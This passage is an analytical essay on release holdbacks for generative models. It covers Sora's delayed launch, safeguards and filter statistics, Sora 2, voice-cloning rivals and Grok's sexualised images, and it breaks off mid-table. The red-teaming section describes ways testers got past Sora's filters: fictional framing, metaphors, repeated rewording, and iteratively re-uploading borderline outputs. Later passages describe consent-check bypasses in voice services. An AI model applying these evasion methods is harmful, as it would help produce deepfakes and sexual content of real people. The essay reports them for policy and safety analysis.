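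## OpenAI held Sora back through the 2024 US election

OpenAI showed Sora on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December, almost ten months later and 34 days after the US presidential election. Advanced Voice Mode, by comparison, reached its first users 11 weeks after OpenAI demonstrated it.

OpenAI gave red teamers and a number of artists, designers and filmmakers access to Sora on the day it announced the model, according to the company's *Creating video from text*. It set no date for anyone else. Sora could already make clips up to a minute long, but it made mistakes, and could show a person biting a cookie without leaving a bite mark. Before putting Sora in a product, OpenAI planned to build filters and a tool for recognising Sora's videos, and to ask policymakers, educators and artists about their concerns.

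### Elections, cost and policymakers

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the company's clearest statement about elections in March 2024, when a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked whether she was comfortable releasing Sora before November. She answered that misinformation and harmful bias were "certainly a consideration", and that OpenAI would not release anything it did not feel confident about "when it comes to how it might affect global elections", as Hetzner reported in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (2024).

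That is a condition for release without a date, and Murati did not say that OpenAI would wait for the US election. In the same interview she said Sora would come out "definitely this year" and perhaps in "a few months" (Shivam, 2024, *Sora*), so it could have come out in the summer. Her statement also applied to elections elsewhere, and India, the European Union and Britain all voted between April and July.

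She gave cost as a separate obstacle. Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and she wanted to bring it down to a similar cost. She said OpenAI had first tried to build the most capable model it could and was only starting to make it cheap and easy to use.

Later in the year OpenAI told CNBC that Sora was still in the research phase "due to conversations with policymakers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo*. OpenAI did not say which policymakers or what they had asked for. By then several Chinese companies had released their own video generators.

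At the end of October, days before the election, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, answered a question on Reddit about the delay. He blamed the "need to perfect the model, get safety/impersonation/other things right, and scale compute", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. He did not mention the election, though a video model could affect an election through impersonation, among other ways.

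The claim that OpenAI waited for the election to pass rests on Murati's condition, the launch date and a February 2024 Bloomberg report that OpenAI wanted to avoid safety risks in an election year. The inference is reasonable, but other facts explain the date about as well. Outside testers were still working on the product in December. OpenAI released a new model, Sora Turbo, which was much faster than the one it had shown in February. The launch was also one of OpenAI's daily announcements that month. If Sora Turbo had been ready in September, OpenAI might well have held it until after the vote, but no public evidence shows that it had to make that choice.

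The launch supports the cost explanation. OpenAI limited subscribers on its $20 plan to 50 low-resolution videos a month, but demand was still so heavy that it temporarily stopped creating new accounts, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). Meeting demand in the spring with the slower model would have been harder.

OpenAI may also have had a legal worry that it did not give as a reason for the delay. Murati could not say whether OpenAI had trained Sora on YouTube videos, and YouTube's chief executive warned OpenAI about doing so.

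### How OpenAI used the ten months

OpenAI's safety report on Sora describes two rounds of outside red teaming. In the first, early in 2024, testers used a version without the safeguards planned for the product. In the second, from September into December, testers in nine countries used the product itself while OpenAI improved its safeguards, and they tested more than 15,000 generated videos. OpenAI credits 20 individuals and Scale AI with the red teaming. The report describes no outside red teaming between the rounds, although OpenAI was running its own tests.

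The testers found several ways around the safeguards. Setting a request in a hospital or a fantasy world made Sora more likely to produce sexual content, until OpenAI added further protections. Some testers used metaphors and left the model to infer what they meant. Others kept rewording a request to learn which phrases set off a refusal.

Testers also used a slower method that was harder to block. They made many videos that the filters allowed, uploaded the most troubling one as the starting point for the next, and repeated this until they reached prohibited content that no single request could have produced. A filter that checks each step separately can miss this, because each step is only a little worse than the one before. Testers also found they could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos, so OpenAI strengthened its filters for uploads.

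The artists used Sora far more than the red teamers did. Over nine months, more than 300 artists from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests, or about six a day each. They were trying to make films, so OpenAI could see from their requests what ordinary use looked like, including innocent requests that its filters might refuse. OpenAI turned some of these requests into test prompts for its safeguards.

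The artists' feedback mostly pushed OpenAI to loosen its rules. They said a visible watermark spoiled their work, and OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one. OpenAI also concluded that a filmmaking tool had to allow more sensitive material than ChatGPT. Both changes make sense for artists, but a video without a watermark is also easier to pass off as real.

### The artists' leak

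On 26 November 2024, 13 days before the launch, some of the artists posted a web page on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora through the artists' own access. They published a protest letter with it.

In their letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues accused OpenAI of using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers when investors valued the company at about $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened, for minimal pay. OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The artists concluded that the programme was mainly publicity and called it "art washing". They did not object to AI as an artistic tool, and encouraged other artists to use open-source video generators.

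OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, that artists had no obligation to give feedback, and that it supported them through free access, grants and events, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024). The artists had volunteered, but OpenAI's safety report, published two weeks later, supports their claim that they had done useful development work. It explains how OpenAI used their requests and feedback to improve the model and its safeguards.

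The approval rule guarded against misuse by keeping unvetted videos off the internet while the safeguards were unfinished. It also ensured that the public saw only videos OpenAI liked. Both are plausible purposes, but a rule limited to harmful content would have served only the first.

OpenAI cut off access for all the artists after about three hours. By then, members of the public had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024). The damage was small because the artists never had the model's weights, so OpenAI could end the leak by switching off a service on its own servers.

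### The safeguards from request to finished video

OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers aged 18 or over, except in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Subscribers could make videos of up to 20 seconds.

OpenAI first checked each request with a classifier, which examined the text and any uploaded image or video, and with blocklists of prohibited words. A customised GPT model also read the text and uploads together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can together make a prohibited request. OpenAI had time for this extra check because a video takes at least several seconds to generate, whereas GPT-4o's speech had no such delay.

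Another language model rewrote requests before Sora acted on them, removing the names of public figures and changing requests for the style of a living artist. If the rewriting worked, someone who asked for a named senator would get a video of a different politician.

Before the user could see the finished video, OpenAI then ran classifiers on it to detect nudity, minors, violence and misuse of a person's likeness. The classifiers sampled two frames a second for child safety and one frame a second for deceptive election content.

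At launch, only a small group of testers could upload a photograph or video of a person, under stricter filters and closer monitoring, and nobody could upload images of minors. The Associated Press reported that only these testers could make videos of humans, but OpenAI's documents describe a restriction only on uploads. They also include rules for text requests that involve people, so other subscribers could apparently still ask for videos of invented people.

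The upload limit probably protected private people more than any other safeguard. Sora could not reproduce a particular schoolteacher's face without a picture of her, so blocking the upload made it nearly impossible to create a sexual deepfake of her with Sora, even if the filters failed. The limit did less for celebrities, whose faces the model could have learned in training.

OpenAI also put signed metadata in every video to record its origin, using an industry standard called C2PA. Videos carried a moving visible watermark by default, and OpenAI's investigators had a search tool for checking whether a suspicious clip came from Sora.

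Each of these has a weakness. Metadata can disappear when someone records the screen or a website processes the file. Subscribers could remove the watermark under the exception the artists had won, and only OpenAI's staff could use the search tool. Provenance also does not help the victim of a sexual deepfake.

OpenAI accepted that some misuse would get past all its safeguards. In its example, a filmmaker might have a good reason to generate a protest scene, and someone else could post the same scene as footage of a real event. No filter can tell the two uses apart, because the deception is in a caption added later.

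### What the block rates mean

OpenAI tested the filters for nudity and suggestive content on about 200 requests that broke its rules. It defined accuracy in two ways:

accuracy at input = (*N* − *I*) / *N*

accuracy at output = (*N* − *O*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of violating samples, *I* is the number that got past the checks on the request, and *O* is the number that also got past the checks on the finished video. Accuracy was 97.25% at input and 97.59% at output. Because every sample broke the rules, accuracy here is the same as recall.

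If users sent a million violating requests and the filters performed as they did in the test, the number getting through would be:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9759) = 24,100

The test was too small to make that figure precise. About five of the 200 samples got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 8,000 to 57,000 videos per million requests.

The two percentages are also surprisingly close. About five or six samples got past the first check, and the second stopped at most one of them. If the two filters' mistakes had been unrelated, almost nothing would have passed both. They seem to have missed mostly the same cases, perhaps because a request subtle enough to pass as text also produces a borderline video.

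A user who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than the average suggests. If each attempt had an independent 2.41% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.9759<sup>*k*</sup>, which passes one half at 29 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a blocked request will usually get it blocked again, and OpenAI can penalise the account. But the red teamers changed their wording each time, and someone determined to misuse Sora would too.

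OpenAI tested a classifier for detecting minors on almost 5,000 images. The company's policy was to reject realistic images of children but allow non-sexual cartoons and drawings of them.

| Type of image | Number tested | Classified as a child | Correct under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
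| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

The last column comes from the counts, because OpenAI appears to have swapped the percentages for the two kinds of adult. The classifier missed 34 realistic images of children. It also wrongly flagged 366 images, which lowered its precision to 81%, but 323 of those were drawings of children. For this harm, false alarms are better than misses, since a wrongly blocked cartoon is only a small inconvenience to the user. OpenAI also acknowledged that age-estimation software may make more mistakes with people of some races.

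In OpenAI's test on about 500 prompts based on synthetic data, the filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%, so about one in nine of the requests it flagged was harmless. That share would be far higher in real use, where deceptive requests are rare. The test prompts may also be tidier than what a real propagandist would type. OpenAI launched Sora in December, so the public never tried the filter during the US election that had prompted much of the concern.

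### Sora 2 came out by invitation

OpenAI gave the first users access to Sora 2, which added sound and more realistic movement, on 30 September 2025, the same day it announced the model. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards, some of which are stricter than those of 2024 and some looser.

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from announcement to release | Almost ten months | None |
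| First users | Paying subscribers | People with an invitation |
| Minimum age | 18 | 13, with stricter limits for teenagers |
| Real people | Uploads only for a small test group | Only users who had opted in |
| Where people shared videos | A website with featured clips | A social media app with a feed, comments and messages |
| Outside red teaming | More than 15,000 videos | Yes, but no total published |

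The opt-in feature, first called cameos and later characters, was stricter than anything in the 2024 version. Users let the app capture their face and voice, chose who could use their likeness, and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included them, including other people's drafts, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

OpenAI reported block rates for Sora 2 too. Its filters stopped 96.04% of sexual content that did not use anyone's likeness and 98.40% of content that did. These figures cannot show whether the filters had improved since 2024, because the new test was probably harder. It used thousands of hostile prompts and a version of the model that did not refuse requests. This time OpenAI also reported how often the filters left harmless content alone, which was between 94.6% and 99.1% of the time.

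The app spread quickly despite requiring invitations. It was at first available only on Apple devices in the United States and Canada (Fortune, 2025), yet people downloaded it more than a million times within days, according to IBTimes UK's *Concerns Mount Over OpenAI's Sora 2 Amid Copyright and Disinformation Fears*, though some of them were probably still waiting for an invitation. By early November, OpenAI had added an Android app and offered the model to developers through Microsoft's cloud.

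Some of OpenAI's own researchers publicly expressed doubts. John Hallman wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary" and admitted that the launch made him uneasy, though he thought the team had worked hard to design the app responsibly. Boaz Barak, who is also a Harvard professor, was both excited and worried, and thought it too early to claim that OpenAI had avoided the mistakes of Facebook and TikTok, according to KnowTechie. Both men were worried about a social network full of generated video, which is a different danger from the deepfakes that had dominated discussion in 2024. Filters on individual videos do little to address it.

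Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought the earlier fear of deepfakes had been excessive. "Society hasn't really decayed because of deepfakes," he said in an NPR story carried by GBH (2025). But he thought an app that made such videos so easy to produce might change how much people trust what they see online.

### Deepfakes of the dead and the demand for withdrawal

Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI restricted such videos only after families' estates and an actors' union complained.

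OpenAI had said that Sora 2 would block public figures and any real person who had not opted in. As written, those rules should have excluded King, Jackson and Rogers, who are dead and could not have opted in, but OpenAI evidently treated the dead differently. Asking their estates beforehand probably would have changed that policy, while more months of red teaming might not have.

In *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter to Altman dated 10 November, the American consumer group Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had rushed the model out. J.B. Branch, who signed the letter, wanted OpenAI to remove Sora 2 from every public platform, citing unauthorised deepfakes of real people and the danger of political propaganda before the 2026 midterm elections.

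The charge of haste is fair, given that OpenAI spent ten months on a weaker model in 2024. Branch was less clear about the remedy. He began his letter by demanding withdrawal and ended it by asking OpenAI to "pause this deployment" and work with legal experts and civil rights groups, which CyberScoop understood as a request to take the tool offline temporarily. He also wanted a process that "provides guarantees" against serious social risks before any release. No developer could give such a guarantee for a video generator, so OpenAI could have paused the tool but could not have met Branch's condition for releasing it again.

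OpenAI kept the app open and changed its rules. In March 2026 it described a version that let users upload pictures of other people if they declared that those people had consented. Pictures of children and young-looking people faced stricter moderation, and shared videos made from a person's picture always carried a watermark, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

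The new upload rule was looser than the launch rules. The characters feature required permission from the person shown, while the upload rule relied on the uploader's word. Someone making a deepfake of a former partner would only have to make a false declaration. OpenAI's Custom Voices service is much stricter and requires the speaker to record a statement. Nudity filters still applied to these uploads, but OpenAI had removed the limit that best protected private people in 2024.

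### The shutdown

OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, less than 17 months after its first public release. OpenAI's notice on its Sora pages says only that the product is no longer available. The company attributed the closure to demand for computing power.

Computing power had limited Sora from the beginning. Murati called it too expensive in March 2024, and Weil listed computing capacity among the reasons for the delay that October. OpenAI withdrew the model because of limited computing power, five months after declining to withdraw it over deepfakes. The app was gone before the midterm elections that Public Citizen had worried about.

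## What a holdback prevents when rivals release similar models

OpenAI spent ten months preparing Sora, and for the last six, people could make similar videos with rival products. The main objection to a misuse holdback is that it may protect hardly anyone if people can do the same harm with another tool, while still denying the model to honest users. This objection's strength depends largely on how many misusers would switch to a substitute.

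### A formula for the harm prevented

harm prevented = misuse per month × months held × (1 − share of misusers who use a substitute)

Misuse per month is the number of harmful acts that people would commit with the model each month if the developer released it. The share is the fraction of those people who would switch to another tool during a holdback. The holdback prevents all of the harm if the share is 0 and none of it if the share is 1.

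The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose people would misuse a model 1,000 times a month and the developer holds it back for 10 months:

- If half of the misusers turn to a substitute, the holdback prevents 1,000 × 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5,000 cases.
- If nine in ten do, it prevents 1,000 × 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 cases.

Small changes in the share of harm that would happen anyway through rival models matter most when that share is already high. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.55, a holdback prevents a tenth less harm, but if it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the holdback prevents only half as much.

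The share also tends to grow during a holdback, because rivals keep improving their tools. Suppose it starts at 0.5 in the first month and rises by 0.05 every month:

| Months of the holdback | Share using a substitute | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.50 rising to 0.70 | 2,000 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.75 rising to 0.95 | 750 |
| All ten | | 2,750 |

The first month prevents 500 cases and the last prevents 50, while honest users go without the model in both.

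The formula assumes that a substitute does as much harm as the withheld model would have. If it does only half as much, the last term becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55, and the ten-month holdback prevents the equivalent of 5,500 cases instead of 1,000. This correction is small for sexual images, where even a crude tool does nearly as much harm, and larger for fraud that requires holding a conversation in a relative's voice.

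No developer has published an estimate of any of these quantities, and public statistics don't supply them. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) cites federal data showing that Americans lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That total includes scams that involved no AI.

### The tools people could use instead

| Withheld model | Substitutes and when they became available | How they compared |
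|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, images; waiting list from April to September 2022) and Imagen | Craiyon, a free website, mid-2022; Midjourney, July 2022; Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Craiyon smudged faces. Stable Diffusion's standard pictures had a quarter as many pixels as DALL-E 2's, and it followed complicated requests less well |
| Voice Engine's cloning feature (private tests from late 2023) | ElevenLabs, January 2023; XTTS, an open-weight cloner, autumn 2023 | No public side-by-side test; in other tests, commercial clones came close to real recordings |
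| Sora (February to December 2024) | Runway's Gen-2, 2023; Kling and Luma's Dream Machine, June 2024; Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, July 2024 | The 2024 rivals mostly gave users clips of 5 or 10 seconds, against up to a minute in Sora's demonstrations |

In 2022, Stable Diffusion, though the weaker model, reduced what DALL-E 2's restrictions could prevent. Users could run Stable Diffusion on a good gaming computer and switch off its safety filter. DALL-E 2 at first refused uploads of realistic faces, so Stable Diffusion soon became the better tool for making fake pictures of a particular person.

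Google's research improved a substitute for its own withheld image generator. In August 2022 its researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator what a particular person, pet or object looks like from a handful of photographs. They had tested the method on Imagen, which nobody outside Google could use, and other programmers adapted it to Stable Diffusion within weeks.

ElevenLabs had been offering voice cloning for 14 months when OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Within days of ElevenLabs' launch, anonymous users had made clones of celebrities read out hateful text, and the company responded by limiting cloning to paying customers. People could also run XTTS, a voice-cloning model from the small company Coqui, on their own computers. Coqui shut down soon after releasing it, but copies stayed online. So when OpenAI began withholding Voice Engine, a large share of the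 people who might have misused it could have used another tool, at least if they were willing to pay a few dollars or install some software.

Cloning a voice no longer always requires installing software. text/plain's *Attack Technique* (2026) describes a voice cloner that runs in a web browser. The blogger judged a clone of their own voice "pretty plausible", although it lacked their usual hesitations and mispronounced contractions. One person's opinion of their own clone is weak evidence of quality, but the blogger notes that an attacker could hide the flaws behind a noisy background or a bad phone line.

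Sora's position was different because good rivals arrived in the middle of its holdback. From February to June 2024, the public had only generators that were clearly worse than the Sora shown in OpenAI's demonstrations. Kling, from China's Kuaishou, and Dream Machine, from the American company Luma, then came out within a week of each other. Kling was hard to use outside China at first, but anyone could try Dream Machine for free. By the formula's logic, the first four months of OpenAI's holdback probably prevented more harm than the next six.

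A substitute can also be something other than a similar model. Someone who wants a video of a particular executive can use face-swapping software, which a gang in Hong Kong used for its loan applications before OpenAI had shown Sora. For political deception, Kapoor and Narayanan's review of 78 cases suggests the substitutes include voice actors and Photoshop, which puts the share close to 1.

### How well rival services blocked abuse

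A would-be misuser can easily switch to another service only if that service accepts them. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports reviewed six companies that sell voice cloning and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*).

IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describes how reviewers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to do so, or to make a similar statement. Descript made them record a consent statement, and Resemble AI also had somewhat better protection, but neither safeguard was reliable. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for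 anyone who gave a name and an email address.

The review tested whether each service would accept a voice without real proof of consent, but did not measure how often people abused the services. It still suggests that someone OpenAI turned away in 2025 could have found a replacement in minutes.

In early 2024 ElevenLabs began blocking clones of candidates in American and British national elections, one safeguard that OpenAI had called for. But such a block protects people only on the service that uses it. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, working with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, cloned Joe Biden's voice on Speechify and used the clone to repeat the message from the New Hampshire calls.

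Speechify had by then added a script for the speaker to read. The Consumer Federation of America found that the company did not check whether the recording matched the script, and that users could avoid reading it by uploading an audio file. The federation's testers also generated speech from typical scam scripts, including one in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail money. Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month. The findings come from the advocacy group's complaint to regulators, and no regulator has ruled on them, but others could easily repeat the tests.

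xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has introduced stricter checks than these. In xAI's *Custom Voices*, the company says that a speaker must read a phrase aloud while software transcribes it live. A second program then compares that clip with the longer recording to confirm that both come from the same person. The company claims that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording. Yet its developer guide, also called *Custom Voices* and updated on 15 October 2026, explains how Enterprise customers can create a voice by uploading an audio file, and describes no consent check for doing so. The company may deal with consent in its contracts with those customers.

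xAI lets each customer team make up to 30 voices by default. It offers the feature only in the United States and excludes Illinois, probably because that state has a strict law on biometric data such as voiceprints. The main difference from OpenAI is that OpenAI's staff decide whether an organisation is eligible before it can copy a voice, while xAI relies on its software for customers who record through its website.

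Social Media Today argued that xAI's new feature "isn't adding any major new safety risks" because AI tools would lead to more deepfakes anyway, though it still expected people to misuse the feature. The same argument would excuse any company that entered the market after ElevenLabs, however weak its safeguards.

### Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice too late

Microsoft had not released its earlier voice cloner, VALL-E. But in late August 2025 it let anyone download the weights of VibeVoice, a model that could turn a script into a long conversation between up to four speakers.

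On 4 September Microsoft deleted the larger version, with about 7 billion parameters, from Hugging Face and took down the code. It restored the project's page the next day without the code. In a statement reproduced on PyPI, a public index of Python software, Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say whether the misuse involved fraud, celebrity clones or something else.

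Volunteers copied the code about two days before Microsoft removed it, and they also saved the models. They kept developing their version and added a way to train the model further on a new voice. Nearly a year after the withdrawal, people could still download the large model from Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, a copy adapted to work with a widely used AI software library. Li (2026) noted in *Microsoft Open-Sources Production-Grade Speech AI* that Microsoft's own page still lacked the speech-generation code in March 2026.

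Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice therefore prevented very little. It may have stopped some casual users who looked only at Microsoft's page, but anyone who searched for the model by name could find a copy. VibeVoice also became a substitute for every voice cloner that Microsoft or another company had withheld.

Microsoft kept a later speech model, MAI-Voice-2, on its own servers. Microsoft says in *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* that its system enforces consent and that customers can use only authorised, licensed voices in production. It can stop serving a customer who breaks those rules, but it could not cut off people who had downloaded VibeVoice.

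### Grok's images of real people

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X, the social network xAI owns. In late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, often to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of the total number of images, one by The New York Times, where the article appeared, and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had previously sued. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, made a third count over a single day. Bloomberg published her count, and it also appears in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per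 hour on X* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | AI models sorted 525,000 images and journalists checked some by hand | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children |
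| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Analysis of the images Grok's account posted | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressed" images an hour |

The counts are fairly consistent. The newspaper's estimate averages about 8,300 images an hour over nine days, fairly close to Oh's figure for one day. The Center's total is higher partly because it included men and children.

The Center also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this on 101 such images in its sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The category is broader than the legal definition of child abuse material. The three counts don't measure how many different people appeared in the images or how many had consented, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves.

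On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to people who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone ask the Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. It blocked altered photographs of that kind worldwide but blocked newly generated ones only where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

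Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* noted in October that Reuters had found Grok producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

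Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries temporarily banned Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its inquiry into X in January 2026. By mid-October it had finished gathering evidence and was still deciding whether X had broken the law. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content*, the inquiry could not cover images made in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how British law treats chatbots. xAI nevertheless restricted that service around the time the inquiry opened, after talks with Ofcom, to stop people from making images of real people in revealing clothing. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, later stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornographic images there.

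The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create, but Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports did not mention Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it that X should have assessed it.

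ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualised clothing when Bloomberg tested it in January. One policy specialist told Bloomberg that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all making a good-faith effort to prevent such images. Their restrictions could not protect the women in Grok's pictures, because X's users could make the images with Grok.

### Default tools and obscure ones

The Grok episode is also the best evidence against the substitution objection. Websites for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, so Grok should have added little if availability were all that mattered. Oh's analysis put Grok at 6,700 new images an hour and the other top five sites at an average of 79.

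It isn't clear whether 79 is the total for the five sites or the average for each. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the total, which would make Grok's output about 85 times as large. If it is the average, Grok's output was about 17 times that of all five sites together, and even if every image from those sites had moved to Grok, they would have made up about 6% of its output.

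Most of Grok's images probably wouldn't have existed without Grok. It was free and already part of a social network, so a user could type one sentence under a stranger's photograph and post the result to the same audience. This suggests that a much smaller share of misusers would turn to a substitute if a popular product were withheld than if a specialist one were.

Oh's comparison cannot include images that people make privately in apps and never publish, and those may be numerous. Musk's post and the public trend also encouraged people to join in, so a popular product that got less attention might attract less abuse. Nobody has measured how many users moved to other tools after X introduced its limits.

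Obscure tools can also reach a mass audience through popular platforms. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argued that the problem of sexualized images on X goes much further than Grok. He quoted a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour, or a girl they knew, without clothes. If X carries posts like that, its users can find a substitute with little searching.

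The argument about default tools is weaker for planned crimes. Steve Kramer found someone to clone Biden's voice within days, and the criminals who deceived the clerk in Hong Kong prepared their video in advance. People who plan like this will spend an hour finding another service, but a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate on impulse may not. Keeping a harmful feature out of a product used by hundreds of millions of people is therefore likely to do more against harassment than against fraud. Developers can do this without withholding the whole model, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it limited uploads of people's faces to Sora.

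### Buying time and answering for one's own product

Holdbacks are also defended as giving everyone else time to prepare, but defences often take longer to put in place than any of OpenAI's holdbacks lasted. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. This was eight months after the worst of the Grok images and more than two years after OpenAI first showed Sora. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images. A ten-month delay would have been too short in both cases.

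A holdback also gives outsiders useful time to prepare only while the substitutes are poor. By March 2024 banks already had to deal with voice clones made with ElevenLabs, so OpenAI gave them hardly any extra time to change their checks by restricting Voice Engine.

A developer can still use a delay to improve its own safeguards, which go on working after the release:

later harm prevented = misuse per month × months after release × share of misuse blocked × (1 − share of misusers who use a substitute)

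A developer might spend ten months building a filter that stops 60% of misuse for the next two years. At the same invented rate of 1,000 cases a month, the filter would prevent 1,000 × 24 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1,440 cases even if nine in ten blocked misusers went elsewhere, compared with 1,000 during the delay itself. That benefit depends on the developer using the delay to build the filter and on users being unable to remove it, which rules out most models with open weights.

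The last reply concerns responsibility, and it would hold even if a holdback prevented no harm. A locksmith who copies a stranger's key for a burglar can't excuse himself by saying that another locksmith would have done it. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, made a related legal point about Grok. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, but she argued that Grok was creating the images itself. The Consumer Federation of America makes the same argument about Speechify's voice clones, and Consumer Reports suggested that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer protection law.

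Musk held users responsible, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Punishing users is reasonable, but it does little for a woman whose picture thousands of strangers have already seen, especially if X's moderators decide that the post broke no rules. They decided this when one victim reported a different post by a user who had altered her photograph.

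Responsibility does not always require a holdback, however. A developer can meet much of it by checking consent and refusing certain requests, which restricts honest users less than withholding the product. OpenAI also had a responsibility to the patient who recovered her voice through Voice Engine.

The formula also hides how companies affect one another. Each company can treat the share of misusers who would switch as fixed, but much of that share depends on what its competitors decide. If all six companies that Consumer Reports reviewed cited the other five as a reason to do nothing, each would be correct that misusers had alternatives, but the six would be jointly responsible for providing them.

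If every hosted service checked consent properly, only people able to run an open-weight cloner would still have an easy alternative. In the invented example, if that lowered the share with an easy alternative from 0.9 to 0.4, the same ten-month holdback would prevent 6,000 cases instead of 1,000. A law that binds every provider, such as the EU's new ban on AI tools for undressing people, can change the share across all of them at once, but it can't recall copies of VibeVoice or Stable Diffusion already downloaded.

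## How a holdback ends

Developers decided when to end their own holdbacks and mostly did not publish a test for doing so. Google said in 2022 that Imagen needed "further safeguards". OpenAI said in June 2024 that Advanced Voice Mode had not yet reached its "bar to launch". Neither company gave a measurement or a list that outsiders could check. OpenAI came closest with Voice Engine, for which it named two safeguards.

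Without a published test for release, a developer can end a holdback whenever a rival's launch puts it under commercial pressure, and declare its existing safeguards sufficient. It can also keep a model back for years without admitting that it has abandoned it. Careful developers lose out too, because they cannot prove they met a high standard.

In May 2024, OpenAI could have promised to withhold Advanced Voice Mode until its speaker check missed fewer than 1 wrong voice in 1,000, using clips from outside testers. OpenAI did measure the check's miss rate, and published the result after release. If a check misses nothing in *n* clips, the true miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so OpenAI would have needed about 3,000 clips without a miss.

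Developers often find the important faults only during testing, so a pass mark set early may measure the wrong thing, and a very detailed one may help attackers. A developer could still publish a provisional test and explain any changes to it.

### Four questions an outsider can ask

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can usually answer four questions from public documents:

1. Did the developer name a specific harm?
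2. Did it state a condition for release?
3. Did the product change during the delay, in a way that makes the harm harder to cause?
4. Did the restriction outlast the launch?

| | Imagen | Voice Engine | Advanced Voice Mode | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Partly: harassment, misinformation and stereotypes, without a particular scenario | Yes: impersonation, especially in an election year | Vaguely: "certain content" in June 2024, then imitated voices in the August safety report | Yes: election misinformation and impersonation |
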